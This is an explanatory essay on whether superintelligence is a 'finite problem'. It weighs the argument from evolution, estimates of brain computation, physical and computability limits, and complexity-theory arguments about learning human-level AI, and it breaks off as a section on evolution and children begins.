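# Is building superintelligence a finite problem, and how fast could engineers solve it compared with evolution?

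## The argument from evolution and what "finite" means in it

Natural selection, a process with no foresight, produced human intelligence out of a finite amount of matter, energy and time. The argument from evolution concludes that engineers, who can plan, measure and copy what works, should be able to build artificial intelligence (AI) that is at least as intelligent, and should need far less time than the billions of years that evolution took. People who find this convincing often shorten it to the claim that superintelligence is "a finite problem".

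For most of its history, the argument concerned machines that nobody was close to building. Many of the largest AI organisations now have human-level AI as a concrete target for the next decade, according to *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a report mostly by researchers at Google DeepMind.

### Intelligence, AGI, ASI and compute

Intelligence here means how well a system does across a wide range of tasks, whatever goes on inside it. The philosopher of mind Chalmers (2010) makes the same choice in *The Singularity*. He sets aside whether a machine could be conscious or really understand anything, because a system with superintelligent outputs would transform the world either way. In 2007, the AI researchers Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter proposed a formal version, the Legg-Hutter score, which is a system's average performance over every task that a computer program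 could in principle pose, with simpler tasks counting for more. Nobody can calculate the score, but it treats intelligence as a continuous scale on which the human level is one point among many.

Human-level AI, or artificial general intelligence (AGI), matches people across nearly all cognitive tasks. Genewein and colleagues use the median person as the standard. Such a system's abilities would be uneven, because software already beats people in many fields and would keep doing so while it caught up in the rest.

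Superintelligence (ASI) is a system that far exceeds people, including large expert organisations, across nearly all cognitive tasks. In an illustration by Genewein and colleagues, an ASI would reliably outperform tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who spend ten years on a single problem with the technology of 2010, and would do so perhaps ten times faster. Chalmers uses a different standard, a system as far above the most intelligent human as that human is above a mouse. There is no obvious way to convert one standard into the other, but both are well beyond AGI.

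Compute is the amount of calculation a machine does, measured in FLOP. One FLOP is one floating-point operation, such as multiplying two decimal numbers. FLOP/s is the number of these operations per second, and confusing the two units produces errors of many orders of magnitude. *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?* (Shulman and Bostrom, 2012) cites Japan's K computer, which ran at about 10^16 FLOP/s, as the most powerful supercomputer of its day. A year has about 3 × 10^7 seconds, so the K computer could do roughly 3 × 10^23 FLOP in a year.

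### Four claims behind one word

Someone who calls intelligence "computationally finite" could mean any of these:

1. It is computable. Some program has the ability, with no limit on how long the program runs or how much memory it fills.
2. It is physically finite. Some such program runs at a useful speed on hardware that could exist in the real universe.
3. It is affordable to run. Some such program runs on hardware that people could pay for.
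4. It is affordable to find. People could discover a program of that affordable kind by a search that they could also pay for.

Each claim is much stronger than the one before it. A table that lists a sensible reply to every possible hour of conversation is a program in the first sense, but it would need far more entries than the observable universe has atoms. A program that needs a computer the size of a planet is physically possible, but nobody could afford to run it. People most often miss the gap between the last two claims. A program that prints the secret key to a strong cipher is one line long and runs on any laptop, but a 256-bit key has about 10^77 candidates, so nobody will find the right program by trying them.

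Building the best possible intelligence is not a finite problem in any of these senses, because the agent with the highest possible Legg-Hutter score, which theorists call AIXI, is incomputable. Programs can approximate it from below, as Genewein and colleagues explain, but no program can implement it exactly. An ASI can be much less intelligent than AIXI.

Evolution produced the human brain, a physical object of modest size, which shows about as well as anything could that human-level ability is physically finite. This ability is also computable if, as is usually thought, a computer can simulate any physical process. The physicist Roger Penrose disagrees, arguing that the brain relies on quantum processes no algorithm can reproduce. Chalmers replies that if Penrose is right, engineers could build machines that use those same processes. Such a machine would not be an ordinary computer, but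 it would still be artificial and intelligent.

Evolution is weaker evidence than it seems that engineers could find a way to build superintelligence. It shows that a finite search succeeded once, but that search had a whole planet and billions of years. A finite search can still need far more time and resources than anyone has. Most of the dispute over the argument from evolution is about the word "affordable" in the fourth claim.

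### From Good to Chalmers

The idea that machines might overtake people is older than the argument from evolution. Alan Turing predicted in 1951 that thinking machines would soon "outstrip our feeble powers" (quoted in Muehlhauser, *AI Risk & Opportunity*, 2012). The statistician I. J. Good gave the idea its best-known form in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any person, however clever, at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one such activity, so this machine could design a better one, and an "intelligence explosion" would follow. Good thought an ultraintelligent machine would more likely than not be built in the twentieth century.

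Good's reasoning assumes that the first very capable machine already exists. It gives no reason to think that people can build that machine, and the evolutionary argument is meant to supply that reason.

Hans Moravec, who worked on computer vision at Stanford, opened *The Role of RAW POWER in INTELLIGENCE* (1976) with examples of intelligent animals, including crows that perceive quantities up to seven without counting and an octopus that works out how to uncork a fishbowl and eat the lobster inside. The octopus matters because its large brain evolved separately from ours, since our ancestors diverged when nervous systems were still primitive nets. Moravec took these cases as grounds for "great confidence that we can achieve the same in short order". He compared this to flight. Birds, bats and insects had shown that heavier-than-air flight was possible, and engineers surpassed them within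 a few decades of having engines with enough power for their weight.

Moravec thought computers still lacked the processing power they needed. He estimated that the human visual system applies 10,000 simple operations per second, each to a whole million-pixel image. The PDP-10, the standard machine in AI laboratories at the time, needed 160 seconds for one such operation, which made it 1.6 million times too slow. Moravec believed that electronics could close a gap of about that size in ten years. Two decades later, in *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, Moravec (1998) allowed more time, expecting cheap machines to have hardware equal to the brain in the 2020s.

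The flight comparison is good evidence that a problem can be solved, but poor evidence of when it will be. People had watched birds throughout human history before anyone built a working aeroplane. By Moravec's account, a better engine made the aeroplane possible, and studying birds could not have shown when that engine would arrive.

Within weeks, John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI research, disputed Moravec's case in a page of notes, *Comments on "The Role of RAW POWER in INTELLIGENCE" by Hans Moravec* (1976). He saw no guarantee that the field's current ideas would yield human-level intelligence even with a billion times the processing power, a thousand times more than Moravec wanted. He also suspected that existing computers could already run a human-level AI if someone programmed them well enough, but he thought nobody knew whether people had the resources to find such a program.

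Moravec turned his hunch into a principle in *Today's Computers, Intelligent Machines and Our Future* (1978), the later version of his essay. He wrote that if a device is too difficult for our technology to build, we should not expect to find it in nature either. He added that if we do find something in nature, designing an equally good one is "not an impossibly difficult task". These two statements are logically equivalent, and whether they are true depends on what "too difficult" means. If it means too difficult today, the principle was false when he wrote it, because no laboratory in 1978 could assemble a bacterium from simple chemicals. If it means too difficult ever to build, the principle is plausible but can't be used to predict when we will succeed. Moravec seems to have partly recognized this, since the revision replaces the 1976 essay's "in short order" with a time span like that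 of other technological accomplishments.

Chalmers gave the argument its standard philosophical form. His premises are that evolution produced human-level intelligence, and that if evolution could do that, then we can produce AI before long. He concludes that, absent defeaters, there will be AI before long. "Before long" means within centuries, and "defeaters" are whatever stops capable beings from using their capacities, such as a disaster, a lack of interest or a deliberate ban. He supports the second premise by arguing that evolution needed no intelligence or forethought, so people, who have both, should be much quicker.

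Chalmers lists possible objections, including that evolution may have depended on a history too complex to duplicate, or on an enormous amount of luck. He adds "mechanically and nonmiraculously" to both premises, so that anyone who believes in extraordinary luck must deny the first premise instead of the second. This makes the argument's structure clearer but leaves the luck objection as strong as before. Chalmers claimed only a prima facie case and was cautious about dates. He put the chance of human-level AI before 2100 at somewhat over one half and said he would be surprised to see it within three decades. He thought the main bottleneck was finding the right algorithms.

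### Shulman and Bostrom's two arguments

Carl Shulman and the philosopher Nick Bostrom noticed that the evolutionary argument, as people usually gave it, ran two different arguments together. They wrote each out in full. They call the first the argument from problem difficulty:

1. Evolution produced human intelligence.
2. If so, human intelligence is "non-hard" for evolutionary processes to produce.
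3. If it is non-hard for evolution, then human-level machine intelligence is not extremely difficult for engineers.
4. If it is not extremely difficult for engineers, they will probably build it before too long.

The argument's conclusion is that engineers will build human-level AI before long. It depends on the claim that a search through the space of possible algorithms can reach human-level intelligence, on feasible hardware, without too much trouble. This would make the problem "finite" in the fourth sense, meaning that a solution can be found with the resources available.

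Nobody in this debate contests premise 1. Shulman and Bostrom grant premise 4, though Chalmers's defeaters apply to it, since a society could decide not to build the AI. Premise 2 is less certain than it appears. "Non-hard" means, roughly, that a smooth path of small improvements leads from the simplest nervous systems to human brains, and that most planets with life end up with human-level intelligence. The alternative is that workable designs are so rare that only one in 10^1000 planets with life produces one. Humans would find themselves on a successful planet in either case, so we can't infer from our existence alone which case is true.

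The argument depends most on premise 3, which moves from biology to engineering by claiming that a problem evolution could solve is manageable for people. The natural reason to accept it is that people are clever and AI researchers keep finding new tricks, but Shulman and Bostrom point out that this optimism needs evidence from outside the evolutionary argument. Without such evidence, premise 3 comes close to assuming what the argument is supposed to prove, that engineers can solve the problem. But anyone confident enough in AI researchers would expect them to solve even problems that are extremely difficult for evolution, and then the evolutionary record adds nothing. So the argument is useful only to someone who has independent reasons to think engineers are at least as good as blind search at this sort of problem, but not so much better that the difficulty for evolution stops mattering.

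The argument from evolutionary algorithms does not rely on human ingenuity. It keeps premises 1 and 2 and replaces the rest with the premise that, before long, people will be able to run genetic algorithms on computers fast enough to match, on a human timescale, all the optimisation that natural selection performed in producing humans. A genetic algorithm is a program that makes many varied copies of candidate solutions, keeps those that score best and repeats the process. If natural selection could produce human intelligence without extraordinary luck, an equally powerful artificial version should get comparable results.

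This version of the argument depends mainly on the compute premise, which is much better to argue about because one can try to put numbers on it. Shulman and Bostrom concluded that a straightforward simulation of evolution would remain out of reach even after another century of Moore's law, the historical trend of steadily cheaper computing. The premise could hold only if clever shortcuts saved an enormous amount of work, and they had no good way to estimate how much. Without an estimate, they say, one has to fall back on the argument from problem difficulty, which risks assuming its conclusion. Both versions also rely on premise 2. If that premise is false, an artificial evolution might have to simulate vast numbers of planets before one of them succeeded.

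Both arguments stop at human-level AI. Evolution never produced anything that outperforms tens of thousands of coordinated experts, so it provides no precedent for ASI and no estimate of the resources ASI would take. Chalmers's argument for superintelligence has three premises: equivalence (there will be AI at our level), extension (AI will soon go beyond the most intelligent human) and amplification (the resulting systems will soon lead to others far beyond that). The evolutionary argument supports only equivalence, so the claim that evolution shows superintelligence to be a finite problem leaves out the other two premises.

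### "Upper bounded by evolution"

People still make this argument, often in terms of upper bounds. An upper bound on a problem's difficulty is an amount of effort that is enough to solve it, though far less may be needed. In *10 quick takes about AGI*, a 2023 post on the forum LessWrong, Max H argues that the difficulty of thinking up algorithms for abstract reasoning is "upper bounded by evolution", because iterative mutation fitted general-purpose reasoning, or the means to learn it in one lifetime, into a brain of about 1,000 cubic centimetres that runs on 10 watts. Max H concedes that running such algorithms in silicon might take a lot of compute, but says the algorithms themselves "can't be too complicated in an absolute sense".

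This claim is about finding intelligence and leaves open what resources running it would take. Commenters challenged its weak point. One objected that evolution works nothing like a thinking agent and had an unimaginably vast amount of physical "compute". Another wrote that a discovery by evolution need not have been easy, only possible. A reply in the same discussion points to combustion engines and computer chips, which people designed with far less trial and error than evolution would need. That is a fair point about engineers and the kind of outside evidence Shulman and Bostrom asked for, although an engine is very different from a mind.

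Another problem is that evolution's search is measured in organisms and generations, while "thinking up" an algorithm is measured in researchers' time, and there is no way to convert one into the other. The bound makes sense when measured in compute, because a large enough computer could in principle rerun the search without any researcher having a good idea. In reply to the commenter who called evolution's resources vast, Max H guesses that this might take supercomputers on the scale of a planet or even a solar system, running for a few years, but nothing the size of a galaxy. That amount of compute is finite, but more than anyone could obtain.

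## The brain as proof that finite hardware is enough, and the limits physics sets

A human brain weighs about 1.5 kilograms, fills about 1.5 litres and runs on 10 to 20 watts, about as much as a dim light bulb. If its relevant behaviour is computable, a finite machine can match it. This is the firmest part of the argument from evolution, but it leaves open whether that behaviour is computable and how large the machine would have to be.

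### How much computation a brain does

Neurons don't do floating-point arithmetic, so nobody can measure a brain's FLOP/s directly. In *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, Carlsmith (2020) asked the more manageable question of how many FLOP/s would be enough for a computer to do every cognitive task a brain can do, given the right software. He consulted more than 30 experts and compared four methods of estimating the answer. His numbers are upper bounds, because a more efficient program might need far fewer FLOP/s than the brain's own methods would.

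He gives most weight to counting the brain's signals. The brain has about 100 billion neurons, joined by 10^14 to 10^15 synapses. When a neuron fires, an electrical pulse (a "spike") reaches its synapses and nudges the voltage of the neurons on the other side. The simplest model treats each nudge as one addition, so:

FLOP/s = synapses × spikes per second × FLOP per spike

Many older estimates assumed neurons fire around 100 times a second. Carlsmith uses 0.1 to 1, mainly because spikes use energy. By one calculation he cites, an average of only 1.8 spikes per second would use more energy than the whole brain normally consumes. Counting one FLOP each time a spike reaches a synapse gives a total of 10^13 to 10^15 FLOP/s. Allowing up to 100 FLOP instead, to cover learning and other synaptic details, raises the top of the range to 10^17. For computing whether each neuron fires, Carlsmith (2020),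 in *New Report on How Much Computational Power It Takes*, allows another 100 to 1,000,000 FLOP/s per neuron, which also totals 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP/s.

The second method is to take a part of the brain that computers can already imitate and scale up the computation it needs. Moravec estimated that the retina performs 10^9 calculations per second, assuming that it detects edges and motion. The whole brain is a thousand to a million times larger than the retina, depending on whether one compares mass, volume, neurons, synapses or energy, so his estimate implies 10^12 to 10^15 calculations per second for the brain. But neural networks trained to predict the retina's output need 10^13 to 10^14 FLOP/s for the retina alone, and the same scaling gives 10^16 to 10^20 for the brain. These two reasonable estimates together span eight orders of magnitude, so Carlsmith is right to give them less weight.

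The third method is based on the brain's energy supply and a thermodynamic limit (explained below), which together suggest that about 7 × 10^21 FLOP/s should be more than enough. The fourth compares how fast brains and computers move information. One version suggests 10^14 FLOP/s or less and another suggests 10^16 to 3 × 10^17, but Carlsmith did not check either estimate closely.

He thought it more likely than not that 10^15 FLOP/s is enough, and gave a less than 10% chance that more than 10^21 is needed. Later work has done little to narrow the uncertainty. *Estimating the Scale of Digital Minds* (2026) adopts his 10^15, while Sharma (2026), in *The Cognitive Kardashev Scale*, uses 10^16 and gives a range of 10^15 to 10^17.

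The main weakness of all these numbers is that nobody knows which biological details matter. The worm *C. elegans* has 302 neurons, and biologists have had its wiring diagram since 1986. When Carlsmith wrote, no simulation behaved like the real worm across a wide range of situations. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) describes models that reproduce specific worm behaviours, but it still lists the question of which details are necessary as unresolved. An estimate for 100 billion neurons should have wide error bars if it relies on a simplification that nobody has fully confirmed in this worm.

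A computer also needs memory and connections between chips, not just FLOP/s. Carlsmith gives the example of the V100, a chip that cost about $10,000 in 2020 and performs up to 10^14 FLOP/s. Ten V100s can reach 10^15 FLOP/s, but holding all the brain's synapses in memory would take 3,000 to 30,000 of them if each synapse stores about one byte. Zanichelli and colleagues likewise find that memory and the connections between chips now limit simulations of mammalian brains more than raw processing does.

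### The objection from Gödel's theorem

Carlsmith assumes that a powerful enough computer could do what a brain does, and says he won't defend that assumption. Genewein and colleagues rely on a broader conjecture, which they call widely accepted, that a computer can simulate any physical process that uses finite resources.

A simulation of the brain probably doesn't need numbers with infinitely many digits, even though the brain is analogue, because noise limits the precision of the brain's signals. By one estimate that Carlsmith cites, a neuron's voltage carries only 6 or 7 bits of usable precision, while a standard computer number has 32. The simulation also only has to be as good as the brain at the tasks, without reproducing one particular person's next thought.

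The philosopher John Lucas made a deeper objection in 1961, and Roger Penrose developed it in *The Emperor's New Mind* (1989) and *Shadows of the Mind* (1994). It starts from a theorem Kurt Gödel published in 1931. For any consistent set of axioms that covers basic arithmetic and whose consequences a program could list, Gödel showed how to construct a sentence G about arithmetic that is true exactly when the axioms cannot prove it. If the axioms could prove G, then G would be false, but Gödel's construction ensures that consistent axioms can't prove G if it is false. So they can't prove G, and G is true.

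Lucas argued that a mathematician can follow this reasoning and see that G is true, while a machine working from those axioms can never prove it, so the mathematician is not that machine. He applied the same argument to every other machine and concluded that none equals a human mind. For this reason, Penrose thinks the brain relies on physics that no algorithm can reproduce, which he connects with the collapse of the quantum wave function.

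The standard reply, which goes back to the philosopher Hilary Putnam, is that the mathematician has shown only that G is true *if* the axioms are consistent. The machine can prove that conditional statement too. To outdo the machine, the mathematician must know that the axioms are consistent, and nobody would know this about a system complicated enough to describe a whole human mind. People are poor judges of consistency even in much simpler systems. Gottlob Frege, a founder of modern logic, believed his axioms were sound until Bertrand Russell found a contradiction in them. Paul Benacerraf added that Lucas's reasoning is compatible with our being machines, as long as we can't work out which machines we are.

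Ordinary quantum effects in the brain would not support Penrose's argument either, because a conventional computer can simulate quantum mechanics, though often very slowly. His argument requires new physics that is uncomputable, and quantum states that survive in warm, wet tissue for long enough to affect neurons. The physicist Max Tegmark calculated in 2000 that these states would collapse at least a billion times faster than neurons operate.

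Lucas and Penrose both chose mathematical insight as the ability that machines would lack. AI systems have since produced a proof that solutions of the forced Navier-Stokes equations, which describe fluid flow, can blow up in finite time, and a computer-checked proof of the Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture about quantum speed-ups, both listed by Genewein and colleagues. It is hard to see what the supposed gap would stop an AI from doing in practice, though these proofs don't refute an argument about what machines can do in principle.

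### An ideal that nobody can compute

Computability causes a different kind of trouble at the top of the scale. The Legg-Hutter score, which the previous section described in words, has a short formula:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ), summed over all computable tasks μ

Here π is the agent, and V is the total reward it can expect in task μ, scaled to lie between 0 and 1. K(μ) is the length in bits of the shortest program that generates the task. A task whose shortest program is ten bits longer therefore gets 1/1,024 of the weight.

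AIXI, the top-scoring agent, starts by treating every computable world as possible, with simpler worlds more probable. After each observation, it updates those probabilities by Bayes' rule, then chooses the action with the highest expected future reward, averaged across the worlds that remain possible. It explores only when the information is likely to increase later reward. No other agent does better on the weighted average across all worlds, although some may do better in particular worlds.

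No computer can run AIXI, because it has to consider every program that might be generating its observations. Some of those programs run forever without producing the next output, and Alan Turing proved that no general method can identify them all. Marcus Hutter also defined a computable version that considers only programs up to a fixed length and running time. Each extra bit of allowed length roughly doubles the computation per move, so a 300-bit limit allows about 10^90 programs. Genewein and colleagues therefore consider such brute-force approximations mainly of theoretical interest.

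None of this prevents a finite machine from being superintelligent. Suppose the agent has a finite number of possible actions and observations at each step, and rewards count for less the further away they are. Then only a limited stretch of the future matters much. A finite table listing AIXI's move after every possible history in that stretch would score almost as well as AIXI, and a longer table would come closer. People make avoidable mistakes, so they score below AIXI, and some finite programs must score between the two. The table would be enormous and nobody could fill it in, so this proves that such programs exist but doesn't provide a way to find a usable one.

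In chess, nobody has computed perfect play from the opening position, yet programs beat every human player. An ASI likewise only has to be much better than people, who are far from perfect.

The score also has a weakness as a measure of real ability, because its weights depend on the length of the shortest program, which varies with the programming language. Changing the language alters program lengths by at most a fixed amount. Theorists often ignore this amount, but Genewein and colleagues concede that it may matter in practice. The formula supports the claim that intelligence has levels above ours, but we can't use it to work out how far above us a particular machine would be.

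### What physics allows

Physics sets its own limits. The physicist Rolf Landauer showed in 1961 that erasing information has a minimum energy cost. Erasing a bit turns two possible states of the machine into one, which lowers the machine's entropy, so the surroundings have to gain at least as much entropy in the form of heat. The minimum energy per erased bit is:

E = kT ln 2

where k is Boltzmann's constant (1.38 × 10^−23 joules per kelvin) and T is the temperature in kelvin. At body temperature, 310 K, this comes to 3 × 10^−21 joules. A 20-watt brain can therefore erase at most about 6.7 × 10^21 bits per second.

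Carlsmith's third method gets its number this way, but converting erased bits to FLOP/s requires an extra assumption. In theory, a computer can do any calculation in reversible steps that erase almost nothing, so Landauer's formula does not directly limit how much a brain computes. Various experts Carlsmith consulted, though not all, still expected the FLOP/s needed to match a brain to be far below the number of bits it can erase each second. The brain looks badly suited to reversible computing because it is warm and noisy, it relies on diffusing chemicals, and a typical spike in the cortex uses at least 10^10 times the minimum energy needed to erase one bit.

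Quantum mechanics also limits how fast a system with energy E can move from one distinct state to another, which gives a maximum of 2E/(πħ) operations per second, where ħ is the reduced Planck constant (1.05 × 10^−34 joule-seconds). The physicist Seth Lloyd applied this limit to a one-kilogram laptop that converts its entire mass into energy for computing. By E = mc², that is 9 × 10^16 joules, so the limit is about 5 × 10^50 operations per second. Carlsmith cites this calculation as an example of a bound too high to be useful, since by Lloyd's description the laptop's memory would look like "a thermonuclear explosion".

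The Bekenstein bound limits the information stored in a sphere of radius R and energy E to 2πRE/(ħc ln 2) bits. A sphere with the mass of a brain and a radius of 7 centimetres could hold about 3 × 10^42 bits. Sharma estimates the brain's actual memory at around 10^15 bytes, or 8 × 10^15 bits. Limits like these show that physics allows systems beyond the human level, but no engineer will ever come close to reaching them.

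### A brain and a data centre against the Landauer limit

Landauer's formula is more useful for comparing real machines. The table compares a brain with a data centre that draws a gigawatt, roughly the scale companies now plan for AI facilities. It uses Carlsmith's figure of 10^15 FLOP/s for the brain. For the data centre, it uses Sharma's figures of 10^12 FLOP per joule in sustained use and total power 1.3 times what the computers draw. For both, it assumes that each operation erases eight bits, the minimum for an ordinary 8-bit operation if the machine doesn't keep the inputs.

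| | Brain | Gigawatt data centre |
|---|---|---|
| Power | 20 W | 10^9 W |
| Temperature | 310 K | 300 K |
| Most erasures per second at the Landauer limit | 6.7 × 10^21 | 3.5 × 10^29 |
| Estimated FLOP/s | 10^15 | 7.7 × 10^20 |
| Erasures per second at 8 bits per operation | 8 × 10^15 | 6.2 × 10^21 |
| Distance from the limit | about 800,000 times | about 60 million times |

On these assumptions, the brain and the data centre are both very far from the limit, but the brain is about 70 times closer. Its lead depends heavily on the estimate of 10^15 FLOP/s for the brain. At 10^17 FLOP/s, the brain would be within a factor of about 8,000 of the limit, while at 10^13 it would be slightly less efficient than the data centre. Sharma puts the brain 1.5 to 3.5 orders of magnitude ahead of current AI hardware, but only by leaving out the lower part of Carlsmith's range.

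The count of eight bits is too low for real circuits, which also erase many intermediate results. An efficient digital design for multiplying two 8-bit numbers erases about 512 bits. By that count, the data centre uses only about 900,000 times the minimum energy. This fits Carlsmith's figure for digital computers in general, which use 10^5 to 10^6 times the minimum energy per erased bit. He reports that engineers expect conventional chips to level off at 10^3 to 10^5 times the minimum, so they still have room to improve before physics becomes the obstacle.

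By the same figures, if matching the brain takes 10^15 FLOP/s, today's hardware would need about 1.3 kilowatts to do it, less than an electric kettle, and the gigawatt data centre could power 770,000 such systems. If it takes 10^21 FLOP/s, which Carlsmith thinks is probably more than enough, the whole data centre could not quite power one.

Genewein and colleagues define superintelligence as outperforming tens of thousands of experts, perhaps ten times faster. A group of 30,000 experts is a finite physical system. At 10^15 FLOP/s each, their brains do the equivalent of 3 × 10^19 FLOP/s, or 3 × 10^20 at ten times the speed, which is less than half of what the data centre provides. That much computing power would only match the experts' work, and the estimate assumes that software as efficient as a brain exists and can be sped up tenfold. Even so, the estimate makes it hard to argue that superintelligence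 needs an impossible amount of hardware.

### Possible, with no price or date

The brain is therefore strong evidence for the first two of the four claims in the previous section, that human-level intelligence is computable and physically finite. Carlsmith's estimates make the third claim, that people could afford to run it, fairly likely, but they are almost no evidence for the fourth, that people could afford to find the right program.

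Finding a program can cost vastly more than running it. Carlsmith gives the example of ResNet-152, a neural network that recognises objects in pictures. It needs about 10^10 FLOP to classify an image, but training it took about 10^19, a billion times more. Nothing about the brain's size or power consumption reveals what that ratio would be for a mind. (The lifetime anchor, which a later section covers, is one attempt to guess it.)

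Copying the brain would avoid the search for a new design, but it is also difficult. The Allen Institute's *How far are we from a human brain simulation* expects that human brains will eventually be emulated, but that it will take a few decades. Hardware speed alone has been a poor guide to when machines will match people. In 2012 the K computer ran at ten times the speed that Carlsmith thinks is probably enough, but nobody had a program that could make it think like a person.

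## Whether complexity theory makes intelligence too hard to build

A search can be finite and still need more computation than anyone could carry out, as with guessing a 256-bit key. Complexity theory studies how the computing resources needed to solve a problem grow as the problem gets bigger. In *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson argues that the amount of computation required matters even for philosophical questions, including whether machines can think. Some critics go further and use complexity theory to argue that people could never do enough computation to find the program for a human-level mind.

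### P, NP and NP-hardness

Suppose a host is deciding which of Ana, Ben and Carl to invite. At least one of them has to come, and no two of them will come without the third. Each person is either invited or not, so there are 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 possible guest lists. Trying all eight shows that four work: any one person alone, or all three together.

This is a small case of a problem called 3-SAT. The input is a list of rules about yes-or-no choices, and each rule requires at least one of three things to be true, such as "Ana stays away, or Ben stays away, or Carl comes". The question is whether any combination of choices satisfies every rule.

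Checking a guest list is quick even for a large party, because the host only has to go through the rules one by one. Finding a list that works is harder, because each extra person doubles the number of possible lists. With 100 people there are about 10^30. The gigawatt data centre from the previous section would need about 50 years to try them all, at one list per operation. With 200 people it would need about 7 × 10^31 years.

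P is the class of problems that some algorithm can solve in polynomial time, meaning the number of steps grows no faster than a fixed power of the input's length n, such as n² or n³. NP is the class of problems whose proposed solutions an algorithm can *check* in polynomial time. A problem is NP-hard if a polynomial-time algorithm for it would give one for every problem in NP. 3-SAT is both NP-hard and in NP.

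Nobody knows whether P equals NP. One informal version of the question, which Aaronson endorses in *P vs. NP for Dummies*, is whether trying the possibilities one by one is sometimes essentially the best method. Most researchers think it is, and so that P ≠ NP. In November 2026, Anthropic and then OpenAI released proofs of VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic version of that conjecture. Researchers had considered the algebraic version a warm-up for P versus NP since the late 1970s, according to Aaronson (2026) in *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen*. P versus NP was still unsolved at the end of that month, when Basu and Sabin (2026), in *Rumors swirl that AI models have already cracked math secrets*, reported on speculation about what would happen if AI solved it.

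These classes describe how the computation needed for the hardest inputs grows as inputs get longer without limit. An algorithm can be impractically slow in the worst case but fast on nearly every input that people care about. A single puzzle of a fixed size can't be usefully placed in any of these classes, because its size doesn't grow.

Finding an intelligent program looks a lot like a problem in NP, because it is easy to check whether a proposed short, fast program fits a set of data by running it. In an article quoted in *Fortnow's paper regarding the status of the P vs. NP problem* (cplxphil, 2009), the complexity theorist Lance Fortnow writes that learning becomes easy if P = NP, because a computer can simply find the smallest program consistent with the data. If P ≠ NP, no such shortcut works for all data.

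### A theorem about learning from human behaviour

In 2024, van Rooij, Guest and colleagues, in *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science*, turned this difficulty into a formal argument against human-level AI. They define a problem called AI-by-Learning, in which an engineer can draw examples from a distribution D. Each example pairs a situation with something a person might do in it. The engineer has to find a program, no longer than some limit K, that behaves in a human-like way slightly more often than random guessing would. Guerzhoy (2024), in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that Achieving AGI Using Machine Learning is Intractable*, restates the condition as:

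Pr[A(s) ∈ B_s] ≥ |B_s| / |B| + ε(n)

Here A(s) is what the program does in situation s, B is the set of all possible behaviours, and B_s is the set of behaviours that would be human-like in that situation. The margin ε(n) can shrink as the size n of the situations grows, but no faster than 1/n^d for some fixed d. If 5 of 100 possible behaviours are human-like, random guessing succeeds 5% of the time. With n = 1,000 and a margin of 1/n, the program has to succeed 5.1% of the time. The engineer's method doesn't have to find such a program every time, as long as its chance of finding one doesn't shrink too fast as n grows.

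This is a very low bar, so a proof that nobody can clear it is more impressive. Van Rooij and colleagues' result, the Ingenia Theorem, is that AI-by-Learning is intractable, meaning that no method solves it in polynomial time. The proof uses another problem, Perfect-vs-Chance, which Shuichi Hirahara's 2022 work had shown to be intractable. The task in that problem is to decide, from sample inputs with yes-or-no labels, whether some short, efficient program predicts every label correctly or no short program does noticeably better than a coin toss. One of the two is promised to be true.

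The argument then runs as follows:

1. Suppose a fast method for AI-by-Learning exists.
2. Give it the samples from a Perfect-vs-Chance problem, as if they were situations and behaviours.
3. If a perfect short program exists, the method has a reasonable chance of finding a short program that beats guessing. Fresh samples will confirm that it does, and the method can try again if it fails.
4. If no short program beats guessing, whatever the method returns will fail on fresh samples.
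5. The method therefore solves Perfect-vs-Chance quickly, which is impossible if NP-hard problems have no fast solution. So no fast method for AI-by-Learning exists.

The proof doesn't depend on how the method works, so it would cover neural networks and anything that might replace them. Van Rooij and colleagues conclude in their abstract that creating systems with human-like or human-level cognition is "intrinsically computationally intractable", and that any AI systems people build in the short run are "at best decoys". Computable, a Dutch technology magazine, reported the public version of this claim, which is that there will never be enough computing power to create AGI with machine learning.

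That conclusion doesn't follow even if the theorem is correct. "Intractable" here means only that the number of steps grows faster than every polynomial in n. The function n^(log log n), with logarithms to base 2, grows that fast, but at n = 1,000,000 it is about 8 × 10^25 steps, which the gigawatt data centre could do in a little over a day. To show that there will never be enough computing power, someone would have to give a minimum number of steps for a particular n, and the theorem doesn't provide one.

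### Which distributions the proof allows

Guerzhoy objects that the argument uses D for two different things. In the informal version, D is the distribution of human behaviour, but in the formal proof it can be any distribution that a computer could efficiently generate, and the method has to work for all of them. Step 2 above needs the second meaning. A method that learns human behaviour well might fail completely on samples from a Perfect-vs-Chance problem, because those samples don't have to resemble anything people do. If it fails, the contradiction in step 5 doesn't arise.

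If D means human behaviour, the theorem is unproved. The proof works if D means any distribution, but then it shows only that no method can learn everything. Computer scientists have known that since Leslie Valiant's work on learning in 1984, and building AGI doesn't require a method that learns everything.

Human behaviour is far from arbitrary, because the situations people face are highly structured, as natural images are, and so are their responses. A model of human chess moves, for example, can assume that players mostly follow the rules. Guerzhoy also shows that the proof's mathematics doesn't change if one replaces "AGI" with "image recognition in ImageNet", a well-known collection of labelled photographs. So the proof would also imply that computers can't learn to recognise these images, which they have done well since 2012.

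This objection seems to defeat the proof as written, but it might be possible to repair the proof. One could argue that people can carry out any algorithm in their heads, so human behaviour must include some patterns that are as hard to learn as any others. Guerzhoy doubts this because people have small working memories and use pen and paper for long calculations. If the training data include those intermediate steps, learning becomes much easier. The algorithms people carry out may also all be close to known ones whose code a learner could read.

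A person can always choose data that nobody could learn from. For example, if they encrypt messages with a secret random key as long as the messages, no learner can predict the output without the key. But no human could predict it either, so failing wouldn't make an AI less intelligent than a human. To repair the proof, someone would have to start from a mathematical definition of human behaviour and find unlearnable behaviour that matters. Guerzhoy claims only that nobody has proved AGI is unlearnable, and doesn't claim to have proved that it is learnable.

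Language models offer some direct evidence. They predict what people write far more often than chance, and AI-by-Learning requires only slightly better than chance. Defenders of the theorem can reply that human abilities extend to an unlimited range of situations, and that success on today's tests doesn't show that a system will still succeed as situations get more complex. That is a reasonable worry about any particular system, but it is a different claim from the theorem, and experiments could settle it.

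### Evolution and children as counterexamples

If the theorem ruled out human-level AI in practice, it is natural to ask why it didn't also stop evolution from producing human brains.

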